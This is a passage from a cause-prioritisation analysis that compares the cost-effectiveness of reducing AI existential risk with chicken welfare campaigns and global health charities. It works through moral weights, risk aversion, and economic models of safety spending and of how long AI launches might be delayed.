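The two scores for chicken campaigns differ only in the assumed welfare range of a hen, which is the gap between the best and worst a hen can feel, as a fraction of the same gap for a human. Duffy's higher estimate, based on Rethink Priorities' research, runs from 0.02 to 1, with a mean of 0.29. The lower one runs from 0.01 to 0.04. Both estimates assume that hens can feel at all, which she considered about 90% likely.

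Chicken campaigns beat all nine of the scenarios that Duffy considered at least possible if she uses the higher estimate, but only two if she uses the lower one. How much a hen must matter for chicken campaigns to win depends on how much risk AI work removes. The hen's welfare range must be at least about 0.006 if AI work removes 0.2 basis points per billion dollars, about 0.1 at Lifland's 3.3 basis points, and about 0.3 at 10 basis points.

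Estimates for shrimp depend even more on the weight. A hypothetical project to reduce ammonia on shrimp farms averts 1,471 DALYs per $1,000 at the higher weights, the best result outside the implausible scenarios. At the lower weights it averts 18.5, slightly less than nets. A reader of Rethink Priorities' launch post for its Cross-Cause Fund argued that a donor could reasonably use even lower weights, based on animals' number of neurons. This would put a shrimp at about a millionth of a human and make the ammonia project worth almost nothing.

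Rethink Priorities now separates the probability that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does. A 50% chance that a chicken feels as much pain as a person has the same expected value as a certainty that it feels half as much. But risk-averse donors will treat the two differently, because only the first is a gamble.

Duffy gave animals no weight when she calculated the value of preventing extinction. That is inconsistent for a donor who uses the higher estimate, because human extinction would also end factory farming. A reader of her report estimated that the suffering of farmed animals is 4.64 times as large as the happiness of all humans. If so, and if farming didn't change, human survival over the next 150 years would add more suffering than happiness. Saving lives through global health also increases farming, because the people saved eat meat, but the same reader estimated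 that this reduces the benefit of GiveWell's charities by only about 9%, counting just the animals eaten in the countries where they work. High animal weights could therefore weaken the case for AI work in two ways, since they raise the value of animal charities and also lower the value of human survival.

### Aversion to risk

All the results so far are plain expected values. Duffy also scored the projects for donors who dislike risk. She drew on models from an earlier report, Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, and considered three attitudes:

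- Difference-making risk aversion is a dislike of spending money that achieves nothing or does harm.
- Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of bets whose odds are unknown.
- "Avoiding the worst" gives extra weight to the worst states of the world, such as extinction or widespread animal suffering, whoever causes or prevents them.

Duffy published the risk-adjusted scores as logarithms. The table below converts a selection of them back to ordinary units per $1,000, with rounding.

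| Project | Risk-neutral | Slight difference-making aversion | Stronger ambiguity aversion | Moderate aversion to the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens, higher weight | 1,132 | 630 | 630 | 1,260 |
| Chickens, low weight | 73 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Malaria nets | 19 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Scenario 7 (10% of effects are bad) | 844 | 100 | 630 | 130 |
| Scenario 4 (10%) | 188 | 32 | 130 | 25 |
| Scenario 9 (45%) | 806 | −500 | −400 | 130 |
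| Scenario 3 (45%) | 88 | −6 | 25 | 13 |
| Scenario 1 (45%) | 13 | −8 | −13 | 2.5 |

Every project in which 45% of effects are bad becomes worse than doing nothing under slight difference-making aversion. A simpler rule than Duffy's, in which a donor counts each unit of harm as k units of lost good, shows why. In scenario 1, the average backfire is about 0.55 times as large as the average success. Since 55% of effects are good, the project is worth funding only if 0.55 is greater than k × 0.45 × 0.55, so it fails once k exceeds about 2.2. In scenario 3, where backfires are smaller, the limit is 3.5. If only 10% of effects are bad, the limit is 26.

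Aversion to achieving nothing lowers the scores further. In scenario 7, $100 million has about a one in 14,000 chance of preventing extinction. The same sum spent on nets at $5,500 per life saves about 18,000 people, and it is almost certain to save many. Under one of Duffy's two difference-making models, even scenario 7 scores slightly below zero.

In the ambiguity aversion column, lowering the probability of extinction counts as doing good in itself, even if extinction would never have happened. The donor in scenario 7 then has an 81% chance of doing good, and the project keeps most of its score. Projects with an 80% chance of no effect, such as scenarios 1 and 9, still score below zero.

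In Duffy's results, aversion to the worst outcomes lowers the scores for scenarios 4 and 7 by a factor of six to eight and hardly changes those for nets and chickens. This doesn't fit her statement that such aversion favours work against extinction, which is also what one would expect. On these numbers, no credible existential risk project ranks ahead of chicken campaigns at the higher weight under any of the three attitudes.

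Difference-making aversion is also hard to defend for a donor who wants the world to go well, because it judges the donor's own contribution rather than the overall outcome. It can reject an option that gives the world at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of value. *Better difference-making views* adds that it may favour doing nothing almost everywhere, since nearly any action can backfire. For example, an action and inaction might be equally likely to cause a tornado through some long chain of events. The tornadoes would happen in different cases, and the donor would give more weight to those the action caused than to those it prevented.

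This objection also applies to chicken campaigns. Cage-free hens need a different amount of feed, which changes how much land farmers use and how many ants and termites live in the soil. A reader told Rethink Priorities that these effects, good or bad, could be much larger than the benefit to the hens. Duffy replied that the uncertainties were too great to model responsibly. For her 2023 results, she assumed that work on animals and global health has little downside, so a donor who worries about every possible harm would trust those causes less than the table suggests.

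### Bringing the inputs up to 2026

The cost of saving a life has hardly changed since Lifland's calculation. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives average costs per life saved for 2022 to 2024 of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccination incentives and $5,500 for mosquito nets. GiveWell also estimates that the $1 billion or more it has directed to malaria programmes will save over 235,000 lives, at roughly $4,300 each. Counting present lives only, AI work breaks even with these charities if each billion dollars reduces AI risk by 0.36 basis points at $3,500 per life, or 0.23 basis points at $5,500.

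Estimates of the risk from AI vary much more. Lifland assumed that $3 billion removes a fixed share of the risk, so the cost per life falls as the risk rises. The next table keeps that assumption and replaces Ord's 10% with other estimates.

| Risk | Whose estimate | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 | $9,900 |
| 3% | AI experts in the same tournament | $1,250 |
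| 5% | AI researchers, 2023 | $750 |
| 25% | AI safety specialists, 2026 | $150 |

AI ranks above global health, at $4,500 per life, if the risk exceeds about 0.8%, and above animal welfare, at $450, if it exceeds about 8%. The two highest risk estimates include disasters that people might survive, so they somewhat overstate the case for AI. The $3 billion figure also dates from when the field was far smaller. If spending has risen tenfold since then, logarithmic returns would make every figure in the table ten times higher.

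Faster AI progress shortens the period the calculation has to cover. Lifland guessed that spending would last 30 years. If the outcome is settled within ten years, only $1 billion of the $3 billion would be spent by then. The cost would fall to $125 per life if those ten years of work achieved as much as he expected from thirty, but would stay at $375 if they achieved only a third as much.

Progress in AI could also reduce the value of the rival causes. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, calculated that a donation to GiveWell's charities keeps about 74% of its value, for three reasons:

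1. There is a 28.5% chance that advanced AI arrives soon and goes well. AI then solves poverty within a few years, and the donation keeps 10% of its value.
2. There is a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. A child saved at the age of two dies at about four, and the donation keeps about 3%.
3. Otherwise nothing changes, and the donation keeps its full value.

This raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to about $5,400. Hazem, a first-year university student, later found that the post had cited an AI forecast that doesn't exist and had given a forecasting group's estimate of catastrophe as 0.75% instead of 25%. He now endorses the post only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions.

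The reasoning is a larger problem than the numbers. If a net saves a child from malaria in 2027, an AI that ends malaria in 2033 doesn't make the net redundant, because without the net the child would have died six years before the AI could help. A good outcome from AI might also make the child's life longer and better. Discounting a donation for the chance that AI succeeds is right only if the donation takes effect after the AI arrives. Discounting for the chance of catastrophe is sound, but it would halve the value of saving a child only if the chance of an early catastrophe were about 50%.

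Campaigns for hens may lose more, since companies often take years to keep their promises. But the data on these campaigns are uncertain anyway. Rethink Priorities estimates ten hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

Rethink Priorities' 2026 model still partly applies the fifth correction. Five of its 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, ignore everything more than 100 years away. Duffy explained that these worldviews keep the far future from determining the whole result, because giving any non-negligible weight to the period after 500 years makes that period dominate a fund's score.

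### Which input changes the order most

| Input | Range | Largest change in AI's standing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of saving a life | $3,500 to $5,500 | 1.6-fold, against global health |
| Time horizon | Present people only, or 120–180 years | 3.7-fold |
| Hens helped per dollar | 3.6 to 29 | 8-fold, against chicken campaigns |
| Welfare range of a hen | Duffy's low and high estimates | 16-fold, against chicken campaigns |
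| Chance of catastrophe | 0.38% to 25% | 66-fold |
| Risk removed per billion dollars | 0.1 to 10 basis points | 100-fold |

The estimate of how much risk money removes has the widest range, and it depends partly on the chance of catastrophe. Over most of that range, however, AI ranks above bed nets and, if hens get the higher weight, below chicken campaigns. The moral weight of a hen has a narrower range but changes the top-ranked cause more often. Switching from the higher estimate to the lower one puts existential risk work ahead of chicken campaigns in seven of Duffy's nine credible scenarios. For a donor who gives hens no weight, the main alternatives to AI are global health, pandemics and nuclear war.

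Rethink Priorities reports a similar pattern in its 2026 model, where the division of money depends at least as much on beliefs about animals' moral weight, attitudes to risk and doubts about predicting the far future as on the cost-effectiveness estimates. Better measurement of AI projects could narrow the range in the last row of the table, but donors would still have to judge how much a hen's suffering matters.

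## Economic models: public spending tests and what AI offers people now alive

A donor with a fixed budget looks for the cause that saves the most lives per dollar, but a government more often asks whether a programme's benefits exceed its cost. Economists who apply this second test to AI risk usually count only people now alive, so their models already include the fifth correction. Some conclude that rich countries should spend enormous sums on safety. Others argue that people now alive have so much to gain from advanced AI that delaying it could harm them more than the reduced risk would help them.

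### What governments pay to save a life

To compare money with lives, governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from surveys, from what people pay for smoke alarms, and from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

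Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this price to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They also expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans in a world of under 9 billion people, the benefit to Americans is

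> 0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million × $7 million ≈ $1.3 trillion

Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, so the package passes even with the lowest value of life and a high discount rate. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, and that share alone exceeds the cost. With assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

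The result gives little information about AI in particular. AI work accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, while measures against pandemics make up over 90% of the itemised costs and would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks like COVID-19. Shulman and Thornley don't divide the 0.1-point reduction among the three risks. If AI work produced half of it, saving a life somewhere in the world would cost $4,000, about as cheap as through the best global health charities. If AI work produced a tenth, the cost would be $20,000.

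They also advise against counting future generations in an estimate and then comparing it with a government's usual spending limit. Almost any work on existential risk would pass that test, and governments would spend far more than most citizens would accept.

### Jones's model of safety spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers a country's spending on AI risk alone. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP (the value of everything it produces in a year) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high.

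In the model, AI has one chance to kill everyone, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. Spending lowers that chance:

> δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, x is spending per person, N is the number of people, and α is how well the spending works. At baseline the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part. Spending z years' worth of GDP therefore leaves a risk of 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ᶻ. The first year's worth lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and the second lowers it to 0.625%.

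The best level of spending satisfies what economists call a first-order condition:

> u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction people lose by consuming one dollar less today. On the right, −δ′(x) is the risk removed by spending that dollar, V is the value of people's lives after the danger, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. If the right side is larger, the country should spend more. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption, and gives future generations no weight in the baseline case.

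| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including a risk of anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, either lowering the risk to 0.1% or making spending a fifth as effective is enough to bring the best level to zero.

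These numbers come from a March 2025 draft. In the published chapter, Jones places the danger within "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade, and still finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports the same Monte Carlo results.

### A mismatch of units

The draft's large percentages depend on a mismatch between years and ten-year periods. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 0.6 years of GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 1.58 years of GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk, so it would cost several times what the benefit is worth.

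The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption. This overstates the value of a life relative to the spending by a factor of ten. With matching units, the first dollar of safety spending at baseline brings Americans a benefit worth about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero.

Because the mismatch is a factor of ten, each result in the draft applies to a risk ten times as high as the draft states. The right level of spending is 15.8% of GDP for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers. Spending anything is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones's conclusion that the country should spend far more than it does can therefore still hold, but only if the risk is higher than the 1% he uses.

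### From a spending test to a ranking

This test sets a threshold for funding, so passing it doesn't put a cause first. Malaria nets pass it too, saving lives at about 1/2,000 of the cost allowed by a limit of $10 million per life.

Jones doesn't report a cost per life, so the calculation here is not his, but it uses his inputs. At baseline, spending one year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, removes 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points) of risk. The first dollars spent reduce risk the most, at a rate of 35 basis points per $29 trillion, or 0.0012 basis points per billion dollars. With 8 billion people alive, that initial rate comes to roughly $1 million per present life saved.

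That cost per life is a tenth of the $10 million limit, if the limit applies to everyone in the world, and 200 to 300 times the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's top charities. Even with a risk of 25%, the median estimate among AI safety specialists, the first dollars spent would save lives for about $42,000 each, roughly ten times the cost in global health.

This is weak evidence against AI safety, because Jones assumed how effective spending would be and did not measure it. His formula also makes the first billion dollars barely more productive than the hundredth. If returns were logarithmic instead, one more year of US GDP could still remove 25 basis points of risk in total, but the early spending would achieve much more. Assuming the world would otherwise spend $25 billion over the decade (roughly the current rate), the next billion dollars would remove about 0.14 basis points,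 at a cost of about $8,800 per life. That is more than a hundred times better than under Jones's formula, and would put AI safety in a practical tie with global health.

In the formula, extra spending also never raises the risk. A reader of the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) doubted this, pointing out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse.

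### Why governments may not pay

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a cost of $1 million per life worldwide is about $25 million per American life. A US government that counted only its own citizens would reject the spending at baseline, even though the world as a whole would gain.

In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's chapter, Chevalier (2025) uses asteroid defence to test what governments pay to reduce existential risk. An asteroid strike, like an AI disaster, could kill people everywhere, and one country's precautions also protect the rest. Chevalier estimates that $3 billion of US spending halved the risk to Americans. If the government spent what it thought the protection was worth, it valued an American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. Most other countries spend almost nothing on asteroid defence, and Chevalier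 expects free-riding to be worse with AI, because countries that ignore the danger can also profit from faster development.

Such free-riding would keep AI safety neglected, which raises the value of a private donation if there is useful work to fund. It would also make work that depends on governments cooperating less likely to succeed.

Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, objects that Jones treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development, when most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect that pace. If safety measures slow AI down, whatever people lose by getting it later must be counted along with the spending.

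### How much risk the benefits might justify

Jones (2025), a set of slides, summarises an earlier paper by Jones on those benefits. In the paper's model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but comes with a single small chance of killing everyone. If every doubling of income is equally valuable to people, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra income matters much less to people who are already rich, the limit drops to 2% or lower. But if AI also halves death rates, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because it makes little difference to them whether they die from cancer or from AI.

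The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make the case for protecting future generations, takes this reasoning further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares building AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His first model offers two choices, to launch such AI now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone at launch, launching raises life expectancy when

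> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how much life AI adds. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

### When waiting is better

Few people propose never building advanced AI, so Bostrom's later models allow a delay, during which safety research lowers the risk but people keep dying of other causes. If the risk at launch starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r, the best delay is

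> t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before AI and m₁ the rate after it. A result below zero means launching at once. The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to a risk that falls by 10% a year. Each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left and adds one.

| Risk if launched now | Years of life only | Future years discounted by 3% a year | Life after AI twice as good | Extra years worth less in a longer life |
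|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the third column because most of the 1,400 years lie far ahead. A better life after AI shortens the wait. The last column reflects the caution that would lead most people to refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

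Faster safety progress doesn't always mean a longer wait. In the simplest model, with an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is 3.9 years if safety work halves the risk every year. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk a year, launching at once is best because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can examine a finished system. He therefore favours developing such a system quickly and then pausing before wide use, often for months or a few years.

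The model overstates the harm of waiting. It uses a constant death rate to give a life expectancy of 40 years, which means that 2.5% of people, or 200 million, die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, because most people alive today are not yet old. The death rate will rise as they age, but if it were 1% when the decision was made, the best delay for an initial risk of 20% would be nearly nine years instead of eight months.

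### Objections from distribution, preferences and policy

Life expectancy is an average, so it doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Taken literally, this means a launch certain to kill 96% of people would pass the test if the other 4% lived for 1,400 years, because the average life expectancy would be 56 years.

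The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch than healthy young people, who can wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would justify an earlier launch. This assumes that they would receive the new treatments.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation measures how long and how well people live instead of what they want. Many people care whether humanity continues after they die, and Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe for a thousand-year life. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds such a system. Bostrom's model includes some caution about gambling with one's own life, but leaves out the value that people alive today place on later generations.

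Haggstrom also fears that politicians and AI executives will use the paper to justify racing ahead. Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the launch date. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by moving development into secret military programmes or by turning into a permanent ban. These dangers count against badly designed pauses, and most don't apply to technical safety research.

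### Barnett's case for acceleration

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues for faster AI development. He doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, so he weighs the deaths AI might cause in this generation against the deaths it might prevent. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point.

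Both judgements are consistent with the numbers. If AI would end nearly all deaths, delaying it by a year means about 62 million more deaths, while each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay therefore prevents as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 points. One of Barnett's readers objected that new drugs take years to test and approve, but delaying AI by a year would still postpone the benefits by one more year.

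Barnett also supports acceleration because he thinks that extinction by AI is very unlikely and that delay would hardly reduce the risk, since planes, cars and anaesthesia became safer through wide use. Neither belief follows from leaving out future people, so a donor who shares Barnett's moral view could still favour a delay because of the survey forecasts. The comparison with planes is also weaker for extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

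Another reader suggested speeding up medical AI while slowing the general-purpose systems that cause most of the worry. Barnett replied that medicine also depends on factories, supply chains and many other industries. He said general-purpose systems would help most because they can do so many jobs, though he thinks this ability also makes them dangerous.

Barnett also relies on the earlier point that AI systems might succeed humanity. A critic answered that this removes the long-term stakes only if a future under AI and one under humans would be almost exactly equal in value. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now would probably only postpone humanity's loss of control. Another critic noted that an engineered disease might kill everyone before AI systems could maintain their own power plants, leaving no successors.

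### Safer AI at the same date

The arguments for speed count against safety work only when it delays AI. On the figures above, each basis point of risk removed justifies a delay of up to about five days for people now alive. A campaign for a long pause could cause more delay than its reduction in risk justifies. The arguments don't count against research that makes AI safer without delaying it.

Bostrom's assumptions make that kind of research more valuable. If people stand to live 1,400 more years instead of 40, preventing their deaths at launch saves 35 times as many years of life. With Rethink Priorities' estimate of a hen's moral weight, AI safety work would need to remove about one basis point of risk per billion dollars, instead of 35, to match chicken campaigns. Lifland's estimate of 3.3 basis points would put AI first, but the 2023 cross-cause model's estimate of 0.2 would not. Discounting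 future years by 3% removes most of this gain and raises the break-even point to about 20 basis points.

The prospect of new medicine strengthens the case for AI much less when the alternative is global health. A child saved from malaria today could also live to benefit from that medicine, so bed nets become more valuable too. The comparison still depends mainly on how many lives each dollar saves.

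Speeding up AI could compete with reducing AI risk as a cause. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, or $290 billion a year. Suppose advanced AI is five years away and spending 1% more each year until then would bring it 1% closer. The extra $14.5 billion would bring AI forward by 18 days and prevent 3.1 million deaths, at about $4,700 each, which is close to the cost of saving a life through global health. But if each year of speedup adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, those 18 days would also cause 4 million expected deaths, more than the spending would prevent.

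## Informal arguments, and the effect of several corrections at once

Many people rank AI risk first without using any of these models. They argue that within a few decades AI could kill everyone alive, so it should rank first whatever weight one gives to future generations, including none.

### From a large risk to the next dollar

Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) starts from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance that AI would transform the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Alexander, a blogger, pointed out that misaligned AI might therefore kill anyone now under about 50 and everyone they know. He saw no need to first persuade people to care about the year 30,000. He also thought longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, would rarely act differently from thoughtful people who plan for the next 100 years.

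Alexander had to invent a case in which longtermists and people who count only present lives would disagree. A donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only present people, while a longtermist would choose the chance of preventing the war. Alexander thought real donors almost never face such a choice.

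Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, made a similar case in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*. He thought the case held if AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, or engineered disease at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He doesn't consider himself a longtermist, and he gives distant generations much less weight than people alive today.

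To reach a ranking, both arguments need more steps:

1. AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone alive today.
2. An extra dollar removes a useful amount of that risk.
3. No other use of the dollar does more good.
4. Therefore the next dollar should go to AI.

Alexander and Nanda argue mostly for the size of the risk, though Alexander also considers what money can achieve. He estimates that a one in a million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through global health charities. He expects that $30 million spent on existential risk could do much better. His figures imply a break-even point of a third of a basis point of risk removed per billion dollars, close to those given earlier. Lifland's estimate for AI work is ten times that, at 3.3 basis points, but the AI programme in the 2023 cross-cause model removes only 0.2.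 Alexander's conclusion therefore depends on which estimate of tractability is right. In a later exchange with Lifland, he added that he thinks extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths, which gives future generations some weight.

At Nanda's threshold of 1% for AI risk, saving a present life costs $3,750 if $3 billion removes 1% of that risk, as Lifland assumed. This is slightly less than the $4,500 for global health, but about eight times the $450 for animal welfare. For pandemics, Lifland's method gives $30,000 per life at Nanda's threshold of 0.1%, nearly seven times the cost in global health. Nanda's own estimate of 10–20% for AI risk gives a cost of about $190 to $375, which is less than animal welfare.

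When Nanda posted *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that showing that a risk is really important doesn't show that it is the best thing to work on. Nanda called this a fair criticism. In the essay, he also accepts that someone could agree with his arguments and still consider global poverty, factory farming or climate change a bigger problem.

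### What would change the 80,000 Hours list

80,000 Hours names four assumptions that probably matter most to its ranking: AGI could transform the world and arrive very soon, existential and catastrophic risks deserve special attention because of their scale, all future generations matter, and work with very uncertain results can still be worth doing. It also explains how the ranking might change without them.

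| What the donor believes | Likely effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| None of the four assumptions | AI stands out less, and factory farming and global health rise |
| None of the four, and animals don't matter | Global health might come first |
| AGI will be transformative and could arrive by 2030, but future generations and animals don't matter | AI and pandemics plausibly stay on top |

In the last row, AI seems to keep first place without the far future, but that row also leaves out animal welfare, AI's closest rival on cost per life. 80,000 Hours doesn't say which cause would come first for a donor who expects AGI by 2030, ignores future generations and still cares about animals. On Lifland's numbers, AI and animal welfare are practically tied for such a donor before any further correction.

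80,000 Hours's reason for the last row is the threat to people alive today, which again concerns the size of the risk. Its general case for AI also includes neglectedness. Qureshi (2026) writes in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by 80,000 Hours, that existing incentives don't necessarily favour work on the most serious risks. On tractability, she says only that the organisation is "hopeful".

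The more money already goes to AI safety, the larger the risk must be for AI to match other causes. If AI safety already receives ten times as much as Lifland's estimate assumed, AI matches global health on present lives only if the risk is at least 8%. To match animal welfare at $450, the risk would have to be 83%. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe if progress is rapid. This is just enough to support the 80,000 Hours verdict for a donor who ignores animals, provided that the catastrophe would kill nearly everyone.

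### When every assumption leads to AI

Some effective altruists distrust any argument that the same cause comes first under very different values. They call such agreement "suspicious convergence." Suppose someone who gives to the opera to support the arts tells a friend who cares only about human welfare that opera is the best cause for that too. The claim could be true, but more likely the donor wants to keep supporting opera.

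The suspicion has a statistical basis. Even when two qualities tend to go together, the best option on one is seldom the best on the other. Tennis players with fast serves tend to do well, for example, but the player with the fastest serve is rarely the champion.

Two standards are more likely to agree on the top option when there are few options, when the standards are closely related, or when one option is far ahead of the rest. A ranking of broad causes has only about ten entries, so even two unrelated standards would have the same top entry about one time in ten. Causes also differ by powers of ten, which makes agreement more likely still. Agreement on a whole cause is therefore weaker evidence of bias than agreement on one charity among thousands.

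AI risk has also kept its first place among causes while the reasons for putting it there have changed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that longtermists used to focus on events that would kill everyone, and now worry more about outcomes that people would survive, such as a small group seizing power with AI. She finds good reasons for the shift, including that AI systems understand human goals better than many people expected and that AI progress has been slow enough for ambitious people to plan how to exploit it. But she also suspects social causes, such as the wish to build alliances with people who find extinction implausible. Bias could explain why AI risk kept its place as the reasons changed, but so could AI being dangerous in several ways.

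The main reply to the suspicion is that people with different values may agree because short timelines give them a shared reason to act. If AI could kill everyone within ten years, it threatens both the people a donor focused on the near term wants to help and the future generations a longtermist cares about.

This explains why both donors should care about AI, but they could still disagree about what to do. Barnett also focuses on people alive today, and he wants to speed AI up. The philosopher William MacAskill foresaw this in a comment on Alexander's post. He warned that people recruited without any appeal to the future might decide that the benefits to themselves outweigh a small risk. He also called agreement between short-term and long-term donors "very fragile", because it could break down as more money went into existential risk. Spending on AI safety has since risen sharply.

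Short timelines may also raise the value of donations less than the value of direct work on AI. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, there is hardly any time to train researchers or build organisations, so tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well. Forethought tentatively concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if the critical period is two to ten years away. Within that range, direct work is most effective if the period is closer to two years away, and donations if it is closer to ten.

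People who work on other causes can be biased too. A reader of *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* worried that these people would ask whether their current work is still useful, when they should ask whether they could do much more good elsewhere.

Some go further and argue that AI makes work on every other cause pointless, because it will either solve the world's problems or kill everyone. But good done before AI arrives still counts, as with malaria nets, and a small chance of catastrophe reduces its value only slightly. AI might also make factory farms more profitable instead of ending them, in which case changing attitudes to animals now would matter more.

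### Two or three corrections together

Lifland's figure of $375 per present life already leaves out the far future. Froolow's estimate cuts the risk from 10% to 1.6%, and a recount that finds ten times as much spending makes each extra dollar a tenth as effective:

> $375 × (10% ÷ 1.6%) ≈ $2,340
>
> $2,340 × 10 = $23,400

Reducing AI risk then costs 5.2 times as much per life as global health and 52 times as much as animal welfare. To match them, preventing extinction must be worth 5.2 or 52 times the present lives it saves. Those present lives count for 1 of the 5.2 or 52, so future generations together must be worth about 4.2 times the present one to match global health, and about 51 times to match animal welfare. With 30-year generations, as before, humanity would have to survive roughly another 130 or 1,500 years.

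The next table starts with a donor who thinks future generations are worth ten times the present one, the low end of Todd's range. It applies each correction to AI alone, then combines them.

| Corrections to AI | Cost per life or equivalent | Compared with animal welfare ($450) | Compared with global health ($4,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $34 | 13 times ahead | 130 times ahead |
| Risk of 1.6% | $213 | 2.1 times ahead | 21 times ahead |
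| Tenfold spending | $341 | 1.3 times ahead | 13 times ahead |
| No far future | $375 | 1.2 times ahead | 12 times ahead |
| Risk of 1.6% and tenfold spending | $2,130 | 4.7 times behind | 2.1 times ahead |
| Risk of 1.6% and no far future | $2,340 | 5.2 times behind | 1.9 times ahead |
| Tenfold spending and no far future | $3,750 | 8.3 times behind | 1.2 times ahead |
| All three | $23,400 | 52 times behind | 5.2 times behind |

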